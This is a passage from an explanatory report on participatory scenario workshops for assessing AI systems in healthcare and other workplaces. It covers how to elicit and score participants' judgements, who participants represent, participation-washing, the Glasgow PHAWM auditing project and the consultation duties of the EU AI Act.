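That is 0.4%, or 1 in 250, without accounting for how often the medicine would harm the patient. The percentages are invented, but a group that estimated each one separately would at least know which to check. The error could also cause harm in ways the story leaves out, so the total risk may be higher.

### Getting better judgements

Having people write down their judgements before they talk takes little effort and preserves disagreements that discussion would hide. Both Sri Lankan teams discussed every score until everyone agreed, yet the two teams' scores differed widely, so unanimity within a team was poor evidence that its scores were right. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that when people saw one another's estimates of factual quantities, the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. But collecting judgements privately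 doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. The average estimate in the METR trial would still have been wrong if each programmer had written one down in private.

The evidence for using several independent groups is stronger. The two antibiotic teams together listed 83 failures, whereas either alone would have listed about 50. Hertzum and Jacobsen also recommend using several evaluators as the simplest way to reduce the evaluator effect, though they don't think anyone can eliminate it.

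The main obstacle to repeating an analysis with a second group is staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical failure analysis takes 96 hours of it, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in children's and adolescents' hospital care in which staff proposed 19 analyses and dropped 7 because the participants had no time. A second two-hour scenario workshop with six nurses takes only 12 hours of staff time, so relying on a single group is harder to justify in scenario assessments.

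Organisers can also include scenarios in which the system works well. Similarly, some of VERA-MH's simulated users have no suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot loses marks for treating them as if they did. A hospital could show nurses ten discharge summaries, five of them faulty, without saying which. If the nurses object to all five faulty summaries and four of the correct ones, organisers learn little from their objections about which summaries are dangerous. Without such cases, organisers can't tell careful participants from those who object to almost everything, though nobody appears to have tested whether adding them improves the judgements in a scenario workshop.

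The most demanding remedy is to record participants' predictions before a system goes into use and check them afterwards. Participants would estimate the probability of a verifiable outcome, such as the discharge tool getting paused medicines wrong in more than 2% of relevant cases during its first three months. Weather forecasters grade such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If the error rate does exceed 2%, a nurse who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a colleague who said 30% scores 0.49. A single good score may be luck, so a fair comparison needs many predictions.

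A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts, which would make a good forecaster look wrong. The hospital can partly avoid this by asking participants to predict errors in the tool's drafts, which it can count even if staff correct every one. It should count them in a random sample of records, because incident reports are too sparse. Shebl and colleagues had only 22 usable reports from three years.

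Participants' predictions have to be checked against a measured outcome, not just their later opinions. Respondents to METR's survey predicted that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable, and METR hopes to question the same people again. If they then report that it did, their predictions will match their later opinions, but both could be too high.

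## Whom do the participants represent?

The participants in a scenario assessment usually represent a range of jobs, but they are seldom a fair sample of a profession and hardly ever have authority to speak for anyone else. Organisers may use "representative" in any of these three senses, and readers may assume that a group described this way meets all three.

### Three meanings of "representative"

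Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word through a century of statistics and politics and concluded that it "can rarely stand alone". Three of its meanings matter for workshops:

- A statistical sample allows someone to estimate how common an opinion is in a whole profession, usually because the organisers picked people at random.
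- Coverage means that the group includes somebody from each relevant role and situation, however few people are in it.
- A mandate means that the people represented chose or authorised the speaker and can hold that person to account.

The six nurses who discussed the discharge-summary tool covered a good range of nursing jobs, including night and agency work, but they were a poor statistical sample. Five of the six opposed using the tool for medicines. Even if the hospital had picked them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all its nurses opposed to this use would run from 36% to over 99%. The six also had no mandate, so their approval would not have committed their colleagues to anything. The group included no doctor, although the story depends on a junior doctor signing a faulty summary.

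*Human-centered design of artificial-intelligence-assisted work systems in healthcare* (Schlicht, 2025) describes two dialogues in Germany with 25 participants from the trade union ver.di, the German Hospital Federation, a health insurers' association, ministries, companies and research institutes. This group may come closer to having a mandate than nurses invited by a hospital, because a union official answers to members. But it may cover the affected people less well, since the list of institutions includes no patients' organisation and Schlicht suggests involving more practising health professionals in future.

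These aims can conflict, as Chasalow and Levy show with the history of American crop statistics. In 1862, a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local harvest, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The reporters were useful because they knew more than their neighbours. By the 1920s their figures were inaccurate, partly because their neighbours misled them, and the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. This required typical farmers, but the department had spent decades recruiting exceptional ones. Random sampling eventually solved the problem, but it ended the department's long relationships with its volunteers.

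To learn what happens on a ward on a Friday afternoon, a hospital should ask a nurse who knows the ward well. To learn how many nurses would trust an AI tool, it should survey a random sample of them.

### Who is missing?

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 participatory AI projects that Delgado and colleagues examined. One researcher told them the team had started with "the people we could easily contact", and regretted leaving out the people the system was supposed to benefit.

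The easiest staff to recruit are permanent employees who work during the day and whose managers will release them. Night staff sleep during the day, agency staff may lose a shift's pay by attending, and junior staff may have nobody to cover for them. Patients, pupils and clients are even harder to include, because organisers may need a parent's consent or an ethics committee's approval.

Workshop organizers can easily overlook people who have left. If 12 of a newsroom's 40 journalists strongly object to a new AI editing tool and 8 of those 12 resign, the share of objectors falls from 30% to 12.5% (4 of 32), although nobody has changed their mind. At a workshop held a year later, the staff would probably seem fairly content.

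Organisers can pay for replacement staff, hold a session at night, collect stories by phone and contact former employees. They also have to choose between hearing new people and keeping the same ones. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops of 8, 6 and 43 people, with new participants each time. This brought in more views, but the members of the public who had invented AI agents in the first two workshops were not at the third, where officials and industry experts discussed whether the public's ideas were feasible.

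### Can professionals speak for the people they serve?

Delgado and colleagues found many projects that used stand-ins. Teachers stood in for children, actors trained to portray patients helped design a health-counselling chatbot, and one company consulted employees who shared a background with the intended users. There are good practical reasons to use stand-ins. For example, a social worker may have met hundreds of children in trouble and can discuss abuse without reliving it. But professionals see people mostly during appointments, and people don't tell them everything.

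Cancer trials show how much doctors can miss about their patients' symptoms. Di Maio and colleagues (2015) compared doctors' and patients' records of six side effects, such as nausea and hair loss, in three trials with 1,090 patients. When patients reported a side effect, their doctors had failed to record it in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the side effect. Doctors may have thought some mild symptoms weren't worth recording, but even when patients said they had a symptom "very much", doctors left it out in 13% to 50% of cases.

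Patients can't replace professionals either. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 laypeople answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from an AI model. Doctors had sorted the AI's answers by accuracy, and the laypeople found the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The model was old, and current models make fewer mistakes, but readers without medical training still can't easily spot the ones that remain.

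The two groups may also prefer different answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) had six clinicians rate the quality and empathy of AI-written replies to patients' messages, while 30 laypeople rated how satisfied they would be with the replies. The clinicians gave their highest ratings to replies about hormone disorders, and the laypeople were most satisfied with those about heart conditions. This is only weak evidence of disagreement, because the groups answered different questions.

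Researchers rarely seem to ask patients and professionals the same questions about the same AI output. *SAFE-Teen* involved no teenagers, but such a comparison would be easy to add. Researchers could show teenagers and clinicians the same chatbot replies on less dangerous subjects and ask both groups which replies a teenager would ignore. Until somebody does this, the clinicians' judgement of whether a reply is medically sound deserves more trust than their prediction of how a 15-year-old would take it.

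In *The Empty Chair* (2025), AI characters spoke for absent groups, such as local business owners, in a student assembly. Their statements seemed plausible, but the researchers didn't check them with any business owners. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) separates representation, which brings people's needs and views into a discussion, from inclusion, which gives those people some power. An AI character might provide representation if somebody checked it against real people, but it can't give anyone power over the outcome.

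Even a model trained on a person's own answers can soon be out of date, because the person's priorities may change. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues about a project in which people compared ways of sharing out resources. Many at first favoured their own neighbourhood, then began to consider poverty and income, and ended with quite different priorities.

### Power and interests in the room

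Many AI workshops bring workers and managers together to reach agreement, although the Scandinavian founders of participatory design expected their interests to conflict. A nurse may not admit in front of the ward manager that staff skip a check when they are busy, even though a safety assessment needs that information. But if no manager attends, nobody in the room can promise to change anything. The simplest solution is for staff to meet alone first, agree on what they want to report, and then present it to the manager together.

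The organiser has power too, by choosing the system and the questions. None of the 80 projects in the review by Delgado and colleagues let participants rule out AI, and only eight involved them in deciding what the system was for. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the projects, since a group that rejected AI at the start would be unlikely to publish a paper about designing it. Published projects therefore provide little evidence of what people would choose if they were free to refuse AI.

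An organiser can also influence a group without meaning to. Schneiders and colleagues opened their public workshops with a short introduction to AI, because participants needed a shared vocabulary. They ask whether a team from a computer science department can be objective when it introduces AI, and answer, "No. Of course not." A hospital could reduce the problem by having a sceptic check the introduction beforehand.

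Professionals may have their jobs at stake. This is a good reason to include them, since they would suffer much of the harm from a bad system, but it also gives them a motive to find fault. Others may be biased in the system's favour, such as a nurse who wants less paperwork or an agency worker who hopes for a permanent contract. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone who knows the work, and the supplier and the managers have interests too.

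When participants stand to gain from what they say, organisers can still take their claims seriously but look for other evidence. Anyone can test a medical secretary's claim that a transcription tool drops the word "not", but the claim that no machine could ever do the secretary's job is much harder to test, and self-interest may influence it more. Reports should state each participant's role and who invited and paid them.

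### Participation as cover

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part mainly to make its plans look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people do tasks that improve a system, often without knowing it, such as labelling photographs to prove to a website that they are human. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views during short projects. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides.

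Scenario workshops are nearly always consultation. Sloane and colleagues point out that as cities began to require workshops before approving building projects, some became performances in which the experts ignored what people said. If a regulator required scenario workshops before approving AI systems, some of those could become performances too. Their paper is a short critique with examples from several industries, so it does not show how common the problem is.

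Delgado and colleagues found that, of 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. An industry researcher told them, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful.

Both views can be right about the same workshop. Two hours with six nurses can be useful in revealing that nobody can put a discharge on hold, but still do harm if the hospital leaves out a hold button and then announces that "nurses helped to design" the tool. Outsiders can more easily judge whether the workshop influenced the design if the hospital publishes what participants asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest.

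The criticism is harder to answer for general-purpose models, which one company builds for millions of different uses. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to involve the public in shaping these models and concluded that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much influence people can have. In one project, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The developers kept the principles that had wide support and dropped the more controversial ones. The participants were a representative sample, but the company still decided how to use their answers.

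Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. Companies have little incentive to share control, and people have nothing specific to discuss when a model is meant for every purpose. A teacher can say more about the risks of an AI tutor in their own classroom than about whether a chatbot should value "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions". Scenarios supply the setting that such questions lack, which is a strong argument for using them. But a school that holds a workshop can change only how it uses the tutor, not the underlying model.

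The researchers propose giving local groups more influence through a layer between the model and its uses, run by bodies such as unions, charities and patients' organisations. Patients' groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects so that each clinic wouldn't have to test a transcription tool from scratch. A journalists' union could negotiate over the use of its members' articles, which no single writer has the power to do. These bodies would also come closer to having a mandate than the hand-picked participants in a workshop. But the examples are hypothetical, and the plan depends on someone paying for the work and on AI companies agreeing to negotiate.

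### Are a few hand-picked people enough?

Researchers who work with small groups have some good replies to the charge that their participants are unrepresentative. The first is that they choose people deliberately for what they know, a method called purposive sampling. This is a better way to cover different kinds of participants than random selection. If 15 of a hospital's 300 nurses come from an agency, a random group of six will include no agency nurse 73% of the time, whereas an organiser choosing deliberately can invite one.

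They can also keep holding sessions until new ones add no new themes, a point known as saturation. It often comes early:

| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) | Interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria | 12 interviews produced 92% of the topics found in the 30 from Ghana |
| Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017) | 40 focus groups with African American men in one US city | 2 or 3 groups produced over 80% of themes, and 3 to 6 produced 90% |
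| Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) | 25 interviews about health care | 9 interviews revealed the range of topics, but understanding them fully took 16 to 24 |

The second study is the most relevant because workshops are group discussions. It suggests that one workshop is not enough and that half a dozen may be plenty, at least when the participants have a lot in common.

However, saturation is less reassuring for a safety assessment, because specific failures such as "the draft lists a paused medicine as current" take much longer to exhaust than broad themes such as "trust in doctors". For instance, the two hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotics listed mostly different failures.

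Saturation also applies only to the kind of people invited. The narrower the recruitment, the sooner discussions become repetitive, so early saturation can be a sign of poor coverage.

The best reply is that a story can show how something goes wrong without showing how often. Chasalow and Levy describe a similar argument among epidemiologists, some of whom think representative samples are essential for opinion polls but the wrong aim for studying causes. Lena's problem in the discharge story could arise on any ward where only doctors can edit a summary and an ambulance is waiting, even if no other nurse has thought of it, but not in quite the same way where nurses can correct the list themselves.

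A report should therefore state the conditions each story depends on, so that another hospital can check whether they apply there. That hospital should also check that the nurses' explanation is correct, because they may be wrong about why a colleague missed something.

### The Glasgow auditing project

Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a British project led from the University of Glasgow, is meant to let people without a technical background do more of the assessment themselves. It began in May 2024, is due to last 47 months, and involves seven universities and 25 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland. The researchers are building software and procedures that patients, professionals and regulators could use to audit AI systems in health, online media, museum and archive collections, and Wikipedia articles.

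*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, which concern SPARRA, a Scottish tool that predicts how likely a person is to need emergency hospital admission within a year. From 96 volunteers, the researchers chose 12 people aged 20 to 74, seeking as much variety as possible and prioritising marginalised groups. They paid each person £40 per workshop. Ten returned for the second of the three workshops and nine for the third. Most projects involve participants for a much shorter time.

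The participants listed the people SPARRA might affect and the ways it might harm them, and the researchers condensed these lists into seven harms. Six received similar ratings for likelihood and impact. The seventh, that inaccurate scores could delay diagnosis for people with little access to resources, stood out.

Participants named harms fairly easily but found them much harder to measure. For the delayed diagnoses, they wanted to use income or employment to identify people with few resources, but SPARRA's data contained neither. One of their proposals was to compare the average score of people with few resources with that of everyone else.

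That comparison could mislead. Suppose 20% of poorer patients need emergency admission in a given year, compared with 10% of other patients. A tool that predicted a 10% risk for everyone would treat the groups equally on this measure but underestimate poorer patients' risk by half. Comparing predictions with actual admissions in each group would reveal the error. The participants had identified a serious harm but needed a statistician's help to test for it.

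Di Campli San Vito and colleagues draw a similar lesson and plan to give future auditors examples, definitions and more guidance. They also plan to consult family doctors, who might notice different harms. Their early results come from workshops about what an audit should involve, so they do not show whether an audit by patients would find faults that experts miss, or whether Public Health Scotland would act on those faults.

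### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The requirement applies only to uses listed in the Act, such as marking students' work or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A European hospital with an AI tool for planning radiation treatment would probably not be covered, because the Act regulates medical devices separately.

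The amended article, which the website RGPD reproduces in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six things that the assessment must contain:

- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

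The organisation must send its results to a regulator but need not consult anyone affected. The Act's introductory notes mention consultation only as an option, which organisations "could" take up by involving representatives of affected groups "where appropriate" (European Commission, *Recital 96*). Such notes help courts interpret a law but create no duties. A different article requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, which is also less than consulting them.

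The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), said that involving affected people and other interested groups is essential to the assessments required by Article 27 of the AI Act. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticised the article's "minimal procedural safeguards".

The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the rules for the listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, Article 27 is law but nobody has to comply with it yet.

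Some companies had lobbied to abolish the assessment. ECNL, a legal organisation that supports civil society, welcomed its survival in *AI Omnibus* (2026). The amended law lets organisations refer to sections of a data protection assessment they have already done. ECNL had recommended this to avoid duplication, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warns that it could become a shortcut that reduces the assessment to privacy.

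Privacy law is stricter about consultation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation carrying out a data protection assessment to seek, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. A hospital that meets with patients for this purpose could also ask them about more than their data.

The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, also has to produce a questionnaire for the assessments. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a plan for assessments with public participation, appeared before any questionnaire existed. The questionnaire can't create a duty to consult, but it could ask organisations whom they consulted and what they changed as a result.
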